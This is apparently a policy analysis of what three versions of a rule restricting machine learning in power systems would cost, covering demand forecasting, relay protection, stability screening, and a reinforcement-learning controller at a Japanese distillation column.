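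In December 2025 the US weather agency, NOAA, began running its own learned global models. The main one predicted tropical storm tracks better than the conventional model but predicted storm strength less well. NOAA also pooled forecasts from its learned and physics-based models and found that the combination beat either alone. A grid operator under version A could still use the physics-based forecasts but would lose the improvement from adding the learned ones. That improvement is smaller than the benefit of having a modern weather forecast at all.

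Britain's recent experience is close to a test of forecasting national demand without machine learning. NESO is rebuilding its demand models with machine learning, but IT problems have delayed them. In May 2026 it expected approval by the second quarter of the year, and by August it expected to release them in the third. Meanwhile, it has relied on older tools. Their error averaged 682 MW in the year to March, about 2.6% of average demand. In March and July, grid frequency never deviated by more than 0.3 Hz for longer than a minute.

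However, the older tools are getting less accurate. The average demand error was 922 MW in June 2026, against a five-year average of 546 MW for that month, and 813 MW in July, against 525 MW. Solar was the largest influence on these errors. NESO's new solar models work well under clear or fully overcast skies but are less accurate when conditions change. Solar capacity has also grown, so the same percentage error now means more megawatts. Output peaked at 15.8 GW on 12 July, while NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* gives a record of 14.0 GW for July 2025. NESO also blames technical faults in the old tools during its move to new IT systems, so the figures do not isolate the effect of lacking machine learning.

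### Holidays, heatwaves and simple regression

Learned models are most open to doubt in conditions that are rare in their training data. Ten years of records contain only ten Christmas Days, one or two for each day of the week. A human forecaster can adjust for this, for example by starting from a similar holiday and correcting for temperature. Evans and colleagues gave their model a marker for bank holidays, but this does not add examples to the training data.

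Decision trees are particularly weak in record heat. A standard tree predicts by averaging past cases that resemble the present one. If the hottest day in the training data reached 38°C, the tree will predict much the same demand at 40°C as at 38°C, even if air conditioning demand is still climbing. A straight-line regression would extend the trend, which may or may not be right. Evans and colleagues judged that neural networks can behave even less predictably than trees outside the range of their training data.

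*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues, compared several learned weather models with the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The learned models made larger errors on record heat, cold and wind, and tended to underestimate how extreme the records would be. The tested models were an earlier generation, but the finding matters for reserves because a grid has the least spare capacity during record weather.

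Older methods also fail in unusual conditions. NESO attributed part of its demand error in the June 2026 heatwave to changes in people's behaviour, and the learned demand models were not yet in use. An unusual event does little harm if forecasters expect it. During the football World Cup, demand fell while England played and jumped at half-time, with almost no effect on NESO's average error. Calendar irregularities can also cause software faults. Quartz handled clock changes correctly, but small parts of its code broke in a leap year.

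Simple regression can forecast well after a sudden change if forecasters keep updating it. In 2021, entrants in an IEEE competition had to predict electricity demand a day ahead after the pandemic had altered daily routines. Joseph de Vilmarest and Yannig Goude won by combining one small neural network with mostly classical models, including linear regression, whose coefficients they corrected as each day's data arrived.

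Regression looks less attractive for setting reserve. Evans and colleagues used it in an early phase, then dropped it because wind, solar, demand and time of day interact in ways that a simple linear model doesn't capture. An engineer can add those interactions by hand, but they expected a good regression to need a lot of this work to match the trees. Version A would therefore cost much less if it exempted regression instead of banning every model fitted to data, although some of the saving would pay for engineers' time.

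### What each version would lose, and what reserve can replace

Versions B and C would keep almost all of these gains, since both allow machine-learned forecasts and advice on reserve. Version C would only require that decisions about emergency disconnection use separate estimates made without machine learning, such as an estimate of how much demand a region has available to cut.

Under version A, NESO would lose Quartz and the learned reserve model. The test results suggest that it would then need roughly 400 to 480 MW more reserve, with 300 to 380 MW due to losing the reserve model and up to 96 MW due to losing the solar forecast. The true increase is probably smaller, because NESO could keep using satellite images and could recalculate reserve every day with a fixed formula. It would be larger if the rule also barred learned weather forecasts.

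NESO's estimate of £30 million for 96 MW implies a price of about £310,000 per megawatt a year. At that price, another 400 to 480 MW would cost about £125 million to £150 million a year, or 4% to 5% of the £3.1 billion NESO spent balancing the grid in the year to March 2026.

On most days, extra reserve could restore the lost reliability. Evans and colleagues compared their model with simply holding a constant amount of reserve. The constant reserve led to slightly fewer shortfalls than the learned model but was larger on average, so the main benefit of machine learning in that test was similar protection at a lower cost.

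An operator cannot always buy the reserve it needs, though. On 8 July 2026 NESO warned of tight margins for the following evening because of high demand in the heat, low wind, unavailable plants and limited imports. On such an evening there may be no spare plant to hire at any price. Holding enough reserve all year to cover a large error would also be too expensive. At the same price, covering another 5.5 GW would cost about £1.7 billion a year. An operator without a good short-range forecast would instead need warnings of uncertain weather early enough to start slower plants.

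Too much reserve can also cause trouble when demand is low and solar output is high. On 12 July, national demand fell to 12.9 GW and solar output reached 15.8 GW. A gas plant has to run at some minimum output to be ready to increase it quickly, and that output would have added to an existing surplus. Batteries avoid this problem, but they run down, so they are better suited to a forecast error that lasts an hour than to one that lasts all evening.

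Reserve must also be in the right place. A power station in Scotland cannot cover a shortage in southern England if the lines between them are already full. The Smarter Networks Portal, where British network companies publish their research, describes a follow-up project to set reserve by region, because the earlier models covered only the national total. Without good regional forecasts, NESO would have to hold more reserve in each region, and a larger national total could still leave a region short.

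## The cost of losing machine learning in fault detection

Extra reserve can make up for a poor forecast, but it can't clear a short circuit, which protection has to disconnect within a fraction of a second. All three versions of the rule would stop a learned model from tripping a breaker. Almost all protection in service already runs on fixed logic, so utilities would have little to remove. The main loss from a ban would be future improvements, which depend on which faults conventional relays handle badly and whether learned models handle them better.

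### How relays decide

Most local distribution lines, or feeders, rely on overcurrent relays. Such a relay compares the current with a fixed level called the pickup, which engineers place above the largest normal load and below the smallest short-circuit current they expect. Once the current exceeds the pickup, the relay waits before tripping, and the wait shrinks as the current grows. On one widely used international curve, the delay in seconds is

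t = 0.14T / ((I/Iₚ)^0.02 − 1)

where I is the measured current, Iₚ is the pickup and T is a multiplier that the engineer chooses. With a pickup of 600 amperes (A) and T set to 0.1, the relay trips after 1.0 second at 1,200 A and after 0.3 seconds at 6,000 A. The delay gives a fuse or relay closer to the fault time to clear it first, so that fewer customers lose power.

A distance relay divides voltage by current. The one on the 40-ohm line trips immediately when the result is below 32 ohms, but a distance relay normally also has zones with a longer reach and a longer delay. A second zone might reach 48 ohms and trip after 0.4 seconds, which covers the last fifth of the line. A third might reach 112 ohms and trip after one second, as a backup in case the protection on the next line fails.

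A differential relay compares the currents at the two ends of a line or transformer. In a healthy line, the current that enters at one end leaves at the other. If 8,000 A flows in from one end and 3,000 A flows in from the other, 11,000 A must be leaving through a fault in between. But when a fault elsewhere drives 10,000 A through a healthy line, a 5% measurement error looks like 500 A of missing current. The relay therefore trips only if the difference exceeds some share of the current passing through, such as 30%. Differential protection is very selective, but on a line it needs a fast communication link between the two ends.

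### Faults that strain fixed thresholds

A high-impedance fault occurs when, for example, a broken conductor lands on dry soil or a branch leans on a line, and the resistance of the contact limits the current. On a feeder with 7,200 volts between conductor and earth, a contact resistance of 200 ohms allows only 36 A. If customers are drawing 300 A and the relay is set to trip at 600 A, it measures about 336 A and does not trip. If the conductor has broken, the relay may measure less current than before the fault, because the break disconnects the customers further along. The broken conductor stays live on the ground, where it can start a fire or kill someone who touches it.

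Engineers cannot lower the pickup to 330 A, because the load on a hot evening would trip the feeder. They can add a more sensitive relay that measures the sum of the three phase currents, which is close to zero on a balanced feeder. But many North American customers connect between one phase and a neutral wire, so the sum on their feeders is never close to zero. High-impedance faults often arc, which makes the current irregular from one cycle to the next. Manufacturers have long sold detectors with hand-written rules for that pattern, but welding machines and arc furnaces produce similar ones. A learned model could in principle distinguish faults from these loads better by combining many weak clues.

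Inverters cause a different problem. A conventional generator can briefly feed a nearby short circuit with several times its rated current, whereas an inverter typically limits its current to about 1.1 or 1.2 times its rating to protect its transistors. A 5 MW solar farm on a 12.47-kilovolt feeder has a rated current of about 230 A, so it would supply at most about 280 A to a fault, less than half of the 600 A pickup. While the feeder is connected to the main grid, the grid supplies the rest of the fault current. If a storm cuts that connection and the feeder runs on local solar and batteries, the overcurrent relay may never trip.

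Software also controls the angle between the inverter's current and voltage, and it may suppress the imbalance between phases that many relays use to identify the faulted phases and the direction of the fault. So two inverters with the same rating but different software can behave differently in the same short circuit. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection*, add that power now flows in both directions on many feeders and that the available fault current varies, which often leads to incorrect or missed trips.

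### How often conventional protection fails

In North America, a misoperation means that protection failed to trip, tripped too slowly or tripped when it should not have. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines the misoperation rate as the number of misoperations divided by the total number of protection operations. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,085 misoperations among 19,370 operations in 2024, a rate of 5.6%. The rate was 6.4% in 2020.

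Regional figures for 2025 are similar. MRO's *2026 Regional Summer Assessment* (2026), which covers much of the Midwest and part of Canada, gives 6.3%. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* gives 6.0%, up from 5.2% in 2021. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives 4.3% for the western grid in the last three months of the year.

Most of these failures have little to do with how sophisticated a relay's fault detection is. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) attributes 41% of western misoperations to incorrect settings and 14% to relays that failed or malfunctioned. In the Midwest, MRO attributes 49% of the 78 misoperations in summer 2025 to human error, including wrong settings, design mistakes and equipment that technicians left in the wrong state, and another 36% to equipment failures. In Texas, 18% of misoperations in 2025 came from the AC system (mainly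 the instruments that measure current and voltage, and their wiring), and 17% had no known cause.

A learned relay connected to a faulty current sensor would receive the same wrong current as a conventional relay. Machine learning could help more by finding bad settings before a fault exposes them. If western utilities had avoided every misoperation due to incorrect settings in 2024, their misoperation rate would have fallen from about 4.5% to 2.7%. Versions B and C would allow machine learning to be used for checking settings, subject to the checks already described, and ordinary fault-study software can catch many of the same errors.

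Unnecessary trips are by far the most common kind of misoperation, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*. One unnecessary trip usually does little harm, but it can do a lot during a larger disturbance. NERC found misoperations in 34 of the 60 transmission events that utilities reported under its criteria in 2024.

In the blackout of 14 August 2003, relays spread a failure while following their settings exactly. That afternoon, three heavily used 345-kilovolt lines in Ohio sagged into trees, and relays correctly disconnected them, which shifted their load to the remaining lines. Shortly after four o'clock, a distance relay disconnected the 345-kilovolt Sammis-Star line, even though it had no fault. High current and low voltage had brought the relay's calculated impedance inside its backup zone. Within about eight minutes, some 50 million people in the United States and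 Canada had lost power. The task force that investigated the blackout identified 14 high-voltage lines that tripped as the Sammis-Star line did.

The same thing could happen to the relay on the 40-ohm line. If failures elsewhere push the current up from 1,000 to 1,700 A and the voltage down by 10%, the impedance it calculates falls from about 200 to about 105 ohms. That is inside the 112-ohm backup zone, so the relay would trip after a second. (This ignores the angle between voltage and current, which real relays also use to tell load from faults.)

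The industry responded with another fixed rule. NERC's standards now generally require a transmission relay to tolerate 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating at 85% of normal voltage, and engineers comply by shortening or reshaping the backup zone. A relay using machine learning might also have distinguished the overload from a fault. But any training set would contain few examples of a grid with several major lines out and sagging voltage, so engineers would have had little basis for trusting the model that afternoon.

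### The evidence for learned detectors

Many studies have examined learned protection, but most rely on simulation. The scoping review by Oelhaf and colleagues covers 119 studies, nearly all published between 2020 and 2024, that used ML to detect, classify or locate faults or to manage related disturbances. Only 19 (16.0%) used real-world data. One trained a neural network on recordings from the Finnish grid, with fewer than 200 real events. Another reported high accuracy in detecting high-impedance faults from real measurements on a 20-kilovolt network, which is encouraging because these faults are hard to simulate accurately.

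The reported speeds are good enough for protection. Several fault detectors respond in less than 20 milliseconds. Islanding occurs when local solar keeps a disconnected part of the grid live. Detectors for it often need 5 to 15 milliseconds, and their reported accuracy is typically above 95%. But most studies do not examine whether the model would fit the memory and processing limits of a real relay.

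False-trip rates are much harder to find. The review reports that 23.5% of the studies gave only general statements about accuracy as a performance measure, which combine missed faults and false trips in one figure. It names five studies that tested resistance to noise and describes missing data as largely unexplored. Other researchers could not check most of the results because 82.5% of the studies gave no access to their data.

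Some of the same researchers then tested the effect of missing data themselves in *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues, 2025). They simulated 9,023 short circuits on a 90-kilovolt grid with eight relays, each measuring voltage and current in all three phases 6,400 times a second. They cut the recordings into overlapping 50-millisecond windows and trained small neural networks, one to detect whether a window contained a fault and which of ten types it was, and another to estimate how far along the line the fault lay. They then removed or degraded parts of the data.

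| Measurements available | Fault type (F1 score) | Average location error, % of line length |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.99 | 7.8 |
| No current | 0.99 | 13.4 |
| No voltage | 0.99 | 20.6 |
| One of three phases missing | 0.85–0.87 | About 9.8 |
| Central substation missing | About 0.99 | 15.9 |
| 100 samples a second instead of 6,400 | 0.89 | 14.7 |
| Gaps of 5 to 20 milliseconds | About 0.99 | 7.5–7.7 |

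The F1 score combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and a perfect model scores 1. The networks performed well with short gaps and a moderately lower sampling rate. They performed much worse when one phase was missing, which can happen if a single sensor or wire fails.

On the 40-ohm line, a location error of 20.6% is about 8 ohms, equal to the margin between the relay's 32-ohm setting and the end of the line. A model with errors that large would often trip for faults on the next line. A conventional distance relay cannot measure distance without voltage either, but its fixed logic detects the missing voltage, blocks the distance function and usually leaves an overcurrent function to protect the line. A learned relay would need a similar check, because a neural network can produce a plausible answer from incomplete data without warning.

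The robustness study provides less evidence about false trips because all its events were short circuits. It did not test whether the model would mistake a starting motor or a newly energised transformer for a fault. The researchers present their method mainly as a way to analyse faults for faster restoration, and they describe conventional methods as still effective for isolating faults quickly.

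### Why 99% accuracy can be poor protection

In the robustness study, 39% of the windows (81,119 of 207,506) contained at least part of a fault. Faults are far rarer in service. The North American grid had 30,014 circuits above 100 kilovolts in 2024, so 19,370 protection operations come to less than 0.65 per circuit, even counting any that involved a transformer or generator.

Consider 1,000 circuits over one year, with 650 faults in total. Suppose that each circuit also goes through 200 disturbances that require no trip, such as line switching, transformers being energised and faults on neighbouring lines. A model that is right 99% of the time in both groups would produce roughly these results:

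| | Faults | Disturbances that need no trip |
|---|---|---|
| Model trips | 644 | 2,000 |
| Model does not trip | 6 | 198,000 |
| Total | 650 | 200,000 |

In that case, 24% of the model's trips would be correct. By NERC's counting method, its misoperation rate would be about 76%, compared with 5.6% for the protection now in service. In a test set where 39% of the cases were faults, 98% of the same model's trips would be correct.

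The general formula is

P(fault | trip) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)(1 − s))

where p is the share of events that are faults, d is dependability and s is trip security. In the example, p is only 0.3%, so the second term in the denominator dominates unless s is extremely close to 1. Overall accuracy hides this completely. A relay that never tripped would be right in 200,000 of 200,650 cases, an accuracy of 99.7%, and would protect nothing.

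The figure of 200 harmless disturbances per circuit is an assumption, and the actual number varies widely between circuits. With 20 per circuit, about 24% of trips would still be false. To match the 5.6% rate in the original example, the model would need a trip security of 99.98%, which allows only about 32 false trips in 200,000 disturbances, or one in about 6,300.

Engineers could measure a model's error rates in the field by connecting it to live measurements but not to a breaker. One hundred relays would encounter about 20,000 harmless disturbances in a year. If the model produced no false trips, that would be just enough to show with 95% confidence that its false-trip rate was below one in 6,300. Missed faults would take longer to test, because the same relays would encounter only about 65 faults a year. Showing that a model misses fewer than 1% of faults requires about 300 faults without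 a miss, which would take between four and five years. Both calculations assume that events are independent and that the trial includes the conditions that matter, but a severe storm may not occur during the trial.

Measuring errors per disturbance also makes a continuously running model look more reliable than it is. A model that checks a new window every 5 milliseconds makes 200 decisions a second, or more than six billion a year, nearly all of them during normal operation. Designers can require several positive results in a row before a trip, but two consecutive 50-millisecond windows share 90% of their data, so an error in one will probably recur in the next. Each extra window also delays the trip. Requiring a conventional relay to detect the fault as well would prevent more false trips, but the model could then no longer trip for a fault that the relay misses.

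### Detection that trips, alerts or predicts

A detector that only raises an alarm can tolerate many more mistakes. If the model in the example sent out a crew instead of tripping a breaker, the utility would make about four visits for every real fault. That could be worthwhile for live conductors lying on the ground, since the alternative is often waiting for someone to call.

The drawback of an alarm is the delay. A relay can disconnect a fallen conductor in about a second, while an operator may need several minutes to check an alarm and a crew may need an hour to reach the site. Dry grass can catch fire almost at once. An alarm therefore preserves much of the benefit where the main danger is that a fault goes unnoticed for hours, but much less in places prone to wildfire.

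Version B would allow the alarm even if an operator opened the breaker in response. Version C would allow a model to send a crew to inspect a line, but it excludes learned advice on emergency disconnection. Its drafters would have to say whether disconnecting one feeder counts as an emergency disconnection or ordinary switching. Otherwise, utilities might give up a useful alarm to be sure they comply.

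Using machine learning to locate a fault after a conventional relay has cleared it avoids this difficulty. Researchers in one study from the scoping review added a neural network to the distance calculation for a 118.5-kilometre line in Vietnam and replayed faults through a commercial relay. The average location error fell from 0.92% to 0.42% of the line's length, leaving a crew about 600 metres less line to search. Versions B and C would allow this use because the network had no part in the trip.

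They would also allow models that predict failures. One group in the review used three years of measurements from real transformers, including oil level and temperature, to diagnose developing faults. Such a model can take hours to produce a result, and engineers can confirm it with an oil test before they take the transformer out of service. If a warning is missed, the conventional relay is still in place.

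The clearest existing use of ML inside protection equipment is a neural network that detects when a secondary arc has gone out. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Hu, Mulawarman et al., 2023), a report from the IEEE's committee on relaying, lists it among existing applications. When a relay disconnects only the faulted phase of a line, the other two phases can keep a weak "secondary" arc burning through the electric field between the conductors. If the breaker recloses while the arc is still burning, the fault returns and the relay usually disconnects all three phases.

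Version B would bar this network if its output could reclose the breaker or block it from reclosing. It is less clear whether Version C would, because reclosing restores a line, whereas a protection function disconnects one. The loss would probably be modest either way, since the older method is to wait a fixed time that engineers expect to be long enough. Some reclosing attempts would fail, and others would come later than necessary.

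Hu and colleagues also list choosing distance-relay settings as an existing application. They class the detection of high-impedance faults and relay misoperations as emerging. Their criteria for accepting AI in the field include introducing it gradually, testing the main risk scenarios and keeping redundancy in case it fails.

### Remedies that do not use machine learning

Utilities can limit the damage from many high-impedance faults without recognising them by their waveforms. After the 2009 bushfires, the Australian state of Victoria required rapid earth-fault current limiters at dozens of substations. In each limiter, a tuned coil between the transformer's neutral point and earth cancels most of the current that would flow into a fault, and power electronics cancel most of the rest. On a 22-kilovolt network, Victoria's rules require the limiter to bring the faulted conductor down to 250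 volts within two seconds, even when the fault would draw only about half an ampere. The overcurrent relay in the earlier example would not respond even to 36 A.

The limiter works only for faults between one phase and earth. It also raises the voltage on the two healthy phases, so utilities may have to replace old insulators and cables. North American feeders that connect customers between one phase and neutral would need expensive changes before they could use it.

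Better sensors can help on those feeders. A conductor that breaks 9 metres above the ground takes about 1.4 seconds to fall. San Diego Gas & Electric has developed protection that compares synchronised voltage measurements along the feeder, uses fixed logic to recognise the break, and disconnects the line before the conductor lands. The system needs sensors at several points and a fast radio or fibre link, and it does not detect a branch leaning on an unbroken line.

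More sensitive relay settings are cheaper but make service less reliable. Pacific Gas and Electric sets relays in areas of high fire risk to trip within about a tenth of a second, and has reported far fewer ignitions on these lines. But customers there lose power more often because the relay no longer waits for a fuse on a side branch to clear the fault. A learned detector that could pick out the dangerous faults might avoid many of those outages, so faster relays don't fully make up for a ban on machine learning here.

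In grids fed by inverters, engineers can change the source of the fault current as well as the relay. Grid codes can require inverters to supply a defined unbalanced current during a fault, which gives conventional relays a predictable signal. Utilities can also install synchronous condensers, large rotating machines that generate no energy but feed several times their rated current into a nearby short circuit. Differential relays need neither measure, because even a small fault current makes the currents measured at the two ends of a line differ.

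Local networks that sometimes run on their own are harder to protect by these means. A conventional relay can store two groups of settings and switch between them when the network disconnects from the main grid, which works if there are only a few possible arrangements. With dozens of branches, and solar panels and batteries that connect and disconnect, engineers cannot prepare settings for every combination, and sensors at both ends of every section would be expensive. A ban on learned relays would probably weaken protection most in these networks, although they serve far fewer customers than the transmission grid and a false trip in one disconnects far less.

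## The cost of losing machine learning in stability and process control

A grid can collapse seconds after losing a line, even when its relays clear the fault correctly, because the remaining equipment cannot settle into a new balance. Machine learning could warn operators of this faster than simulation can, choose the response, or run the equipment directly. The best field evidence comes from a chemical plant, where a learned controller has operated two valves for years. Most published results for power grids still come from simulators.

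### Frequency, voltage and generators in step

Frequency instability starts with a shortage or surplus of power, as when the loss of two reactors would slow every generator in Texas.

Transient instability occurs when some generators fall out of step with the rest. In normal service each rotor runs at a small angle ahead of the grid it feeds, and the power it delivers rises with the sine of that angle, up to a maximum at 90 degrees. A nearby short circuit can block the output while the turbine keeps pushing, so the rotor speeds up. If the fault blocks the whole output of a machine at full power, the angle grows by roughly

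90f₀t²/H degrees

where f₀ is the grid's frequency, t is the duration of the fault in seconds, and H is the machine's rotational energy divided by its rated power. At 60 Hz, with H equal to 4 seconds, the angle grows by 13.5 degrees in a tenth of a second and by 121.5 degrees in three tenths. Beyond some angle the grid can no longer pull the rotor back, and protection has to disconnect the machine.

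Voltage depends mainly on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the magnetic and electric fields of its equipment. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that coils absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, while capacitors supply it and raise the voltage. A transmission line does both. The amount it supplies depends on the square of its voltage and stays fairly constant, but the amount it absorbs depends on the square of its current. Halving the current cuts the absorption to a quarter, so a lightly loaded line raises the voltage. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so equipment near a voltage problem has to correct it.

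### Why operators cannot simulate every failure

The program that tests the loss of each line and generator in turn usually calculates only the flows and voltages at which the grid would settle, not whether it would reach that state. To check that, engineers need a dynamic simulation, which follows generators, controls and relays through the seconds after a fault in very small time steps.

*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports simulations of a synthetic grid with 2,000 buses, the junctions where lines and equipment meet. Simulating 53 events took 810 seconds in one version of the grid and 948 in another, or 15 to 18 seconds per event on one processor core. At that rate, simulating a list of 2,000 single failures would take more than eight hours on one core, or about five minutes on 100 cores. The same list contains nearly two million possible pairs of failures, and simulating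 them all would take about 350 days on one core. Even on 1,000 cores it would take more than eight hours, and the grid would be in a different state by then.

Operators therefore simulate a selected list of cases, many of them in advance, and use the results to limit how much power may flow through each part of the grid. They set these limits cautiously because conditions on the day will differ from those they studied. A faster method would let them check more cases and perhaps run closer to the true limit, in which case much of the benefit would be cheaper power rather than fewer blackouts.

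### Predicting whether the grid would survive

To build a learned predictor, engineers simulate tens of thousands of faults, label each result stable or unstable, and train a model to predict the label from grid measurements. Because the slow simulations are done beforehand, the trained model can produce a prediction in milliseconds. It can screen possible faults before they occur, or use the first few cycles of measurements after an actual fault to predict whether the grid will remain stable.

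Researchers have studied ML for transient stability extensively. *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a review from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), gives the topic more space than any other grid application of ML. It also warns that safety, transparency and trust affect whether such tools work in practice. Studies on small test grids often report accuracies of 98% or more, but as with learned relays, a single accuracy figure does not show the errors that matter.

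Suppose a control room has to screen 10,000 possible events, of which 100 would make the grid unstable. A model that catches 99% of the dangerous events and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones would send 297 events to full simulation. If each simulation takes 15 seconds on one core, 100 cores would finish those events in about 45 seconds, while the whole list would take 25 minutes. The model would also label one dangerous event safe, so nobody would simulate it. Engineers can reduce such misses by lowering the threshold for flagging an event. If the model then caught 99.9% of dangerous events and flagged 10% of safe ones, the simulations would take under three minutes and the expected number of misses would fall to 0.1.

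False alarms in screening do little harm because simulation corrects them, so screening is a much easier job for ML than tripping a breaker. Misses are harder to measure because the labels come from a simulator. If the simulator leaves out a relay or incorrectly models how customers' equipment reacts to voltage, the ML model learns the same mistake and can still score 99% in testing.

Under a ban, operators could still screen events faster than simulation allows. Albustami and Taha's screening method, which contains no ML, simplifies the equations that describe the grid around its present state and calculates how far each event would push the voltage at each plant's relay. For the same 53 events it took 110 and 76 seconds, between 7 and 13 times faster than simulation. They checked it against 318 simulated cases, 77 of them dangerous. It flagged all 77, along with four safe ones, and never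 certified as safe a plant that then tripped. This is a strong result, but the method covers only chains of overvoltage trips, and the researchers tested it on artificial grids. A learned model may still be faster on large grids or cover more kinds of instability.

Operational use of machine learning seems rare, judging by NERC's survey and ERCOT's list of tools. Control rooms already have conventional stability programs, and *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic et al., 2021) reports that staff are traditionally hesitant to accept new tools. One condition it gives for acceptance is that operators can take manual control if a tool fails.

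Versions B and C of the rule would allow a learned predictor that advises operators on ordinary dispatch. Version A would bar it, even if it only screened cases for a full simulation, because the screening would determine which dangers operators see. Since few operators use such models today, the immediate loss under version A would be small.

### Reinforcement learning for emergency load shedding

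Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The program tries actions in a simulator, gets a score for each result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that lead to higher total scores.

From about 2019, researchers at PNNL applied this to slow voltage recovery after short circuits. Air conditioner motors can stall during a short circuit and draw so much current that the voltage stays low for many seconds after relays have cleared the fault. The usual remedy is an undervoltage relay, which disconnects a fixed block of customers when the voltage stays below a threshold for a set time. PNNL's controller instead used voltage measurements every tenth of a second to determine whether to disconnect another 20% of the load at each of several substations. It was meant to restore the voltage to 80% of normal within 0.33 seconds of the fault clearing, 90% within 0.5 seconds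 and 95% within 1.5 seconds.

The researchers tested their controllers on simulated grids, first with 39 buses and later with 300. The learned controllers generally scored better than fixed undervoltage relays on a measure that penalised both slow recovery and lost load. They needed far less computing time during the emergency than model predictive control, a conventional method that solves a new optimisation problem at every step. But their advantage over the relays depends on how well the researchers had tuned the relays, and none of these tests involved a grid serving real customers.

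Versions B and C would bar this controller, B because it issues commands and C because it carries out emergency disconnection. For now, the loss would be a promising experiment. Undervoltage relays would remain in use and would probably disconnect more customers than necessary in some emergencies.

### Competitions to run a simulated network

Grid operators can often relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines connect inside a substation, which costs almost nothing compared with paying power plants to change their output. But choosing a change is difficult because even a grid with a few dozen substations has tens of thousands of possible single changes, and far more possible sequences of changes.

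RTE, the French transmission operator, started the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019 to see whether ML could search these options. Entrants' programs ran a simulated grid in five-minute steps. They could switch lines, rearrange substations and adjust generators, and a run ended when the grid could no longer supply its customers. In the 2020 contest, doing nothing scored 0 and surviving every scenario scored 80, with up to 20 more points for reducing costs. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks, scoring about 59 in the one where an opponent disconnected lines and much less in the one where the share of renewable energy varied.

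Baidu's program combined a neural network with a conventional grid simulator. The network proposed a short list of actions, and the program tested them in the simulator before choosing one. ML helped mainly by narrowing the options, much as a stability predictor would. An operator under version B could keep that benefit by having the program recommend changes.

In 2020, researchers from an institute of State Grid, China's largest grid company, reported installing a reinforcement-learning program in the control centre for Jiangsu province. It exchanged data with the centre's main software every five minutes and calculated voltage-control actions in under a second. The published tests used snapshots of the real grid, so they show that the program could work with live data but give little evidence of how its actions affected the physical equipment.

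Researchers were still building benchmarks in 2025. *RL2Grid* (2025), by Enrico Marchesini and colleagues, is a set of benchmark tasks designed with grid operators and built on RTE's simulator. They tried standard algorithms on the tasks and concluded that real systems need new methods that can handle long time horizons and hard physical limits. If progress is now rapid, a ban would reduce reliability more in a few years than it would today, but the results so far do not allow an estimate of how much more.

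### The chemical plant in Yokkaichi

A distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, offers better evidence because its controller moves real valves. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators have to keep the liquid in the column near a target level. Product quality falls if the level drifts, but using too much steam to hold it steady wastes energy. Operators also want to use as much of the plant's waste heat as possible. Rain or snow can change conditions suddenly.

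The plant had tried to automate two of the valves with conventional methods. PID, the most common industrial controller, adjusts a valve according to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Advanced process control adds a mathematical model that predicts how the process will respond. Neither worked well enough on these valves, so operators set them by hand.

The equipment maker Yokogawa and the plant's owner at the time, JSR, let a reinforcement-learning controller run the valves from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the controller ran for 840 hours, that staff had to do little except monitor it, and that all the product met the required standard. The companies had prepared for about a year and a half. They trained the controller on a simulator built from the plant's design data and checked its choices against past operating records, including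 periods when something had gone wrong. They then ran it on live data while operators typed its recommended settings into the control system, before letting it control the valves directly.

The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40% less steam than manual control and remained stable through a year in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. The 40% figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, not the plant's total energy use. Yokogawa's later account, *"A world's first" is now routine*, adds that the controller keeps the level within 5% of its target and is still in use.

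All these figures come from the companies, which had reason to publicise a success. They compare the learned controller with human operators because conventional automation had already failed on this task. The comparison is therefore a fair guide to what ENEOS Materials would lose under versions A and B, unless someone has since found a conventional controller that works. Most of the known loss would be energy and labour. Yokogawa also says that the system prevents human error, which would improve reliability, but it gives no count of errors before and after.

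Version C would allow the controller because the plant's protection does not depend on it. The existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, stayed in place, and the control system still worked alongside separate emergency shutoff and fire protection equipment. Staff can also stop the AI and set the two valves themselves, but this fallback depends on operators who still know how. During the 35-day test, operators phoned their managers several times to ask if they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They later grew comfortable with it, which helps day-to-day operation but could make them slower to notice a real fault.

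### When conditions differ from the training data

A learned controller changes the process it has to control. One poor action can move the process into a state that was rare in training, where the next action is more likely to be poor as well. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, so high average accuracy gives less assurance for a controller than for a forecast. A grid controller that acts every five minutes makes 2,016 decisions a week. If each decision independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disastrous, the controller would have only a 13% chance of getting through a week without a disaster.

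Training in a simulator adds another source of distribution shift, since no simulator matches a plant exactly and the plant itself changes as pipes foul, valves wear and crews replace parts. The year of operation at Yokkaichi provides some evidence on this point, because it covered all four seasons and so tested the control model in changing weather. Yokogawa also said in 2023 that the same model could remain in use after workers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, but it later reported that a new, more stable version began operating after that shutdown, in April 2022.

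Both statements can be true, because the old model may have been usable even though the companies chose to improve it. But then the year-long result comes mostly from the new version, so it is weaker evidence that a learned controller can handle a modified plant without retraining. A grid changes much more than a distillation column. Lines go out for maintenance every day, new solar farms connect every month, and the most dangerous states are ones the grid has never been in.

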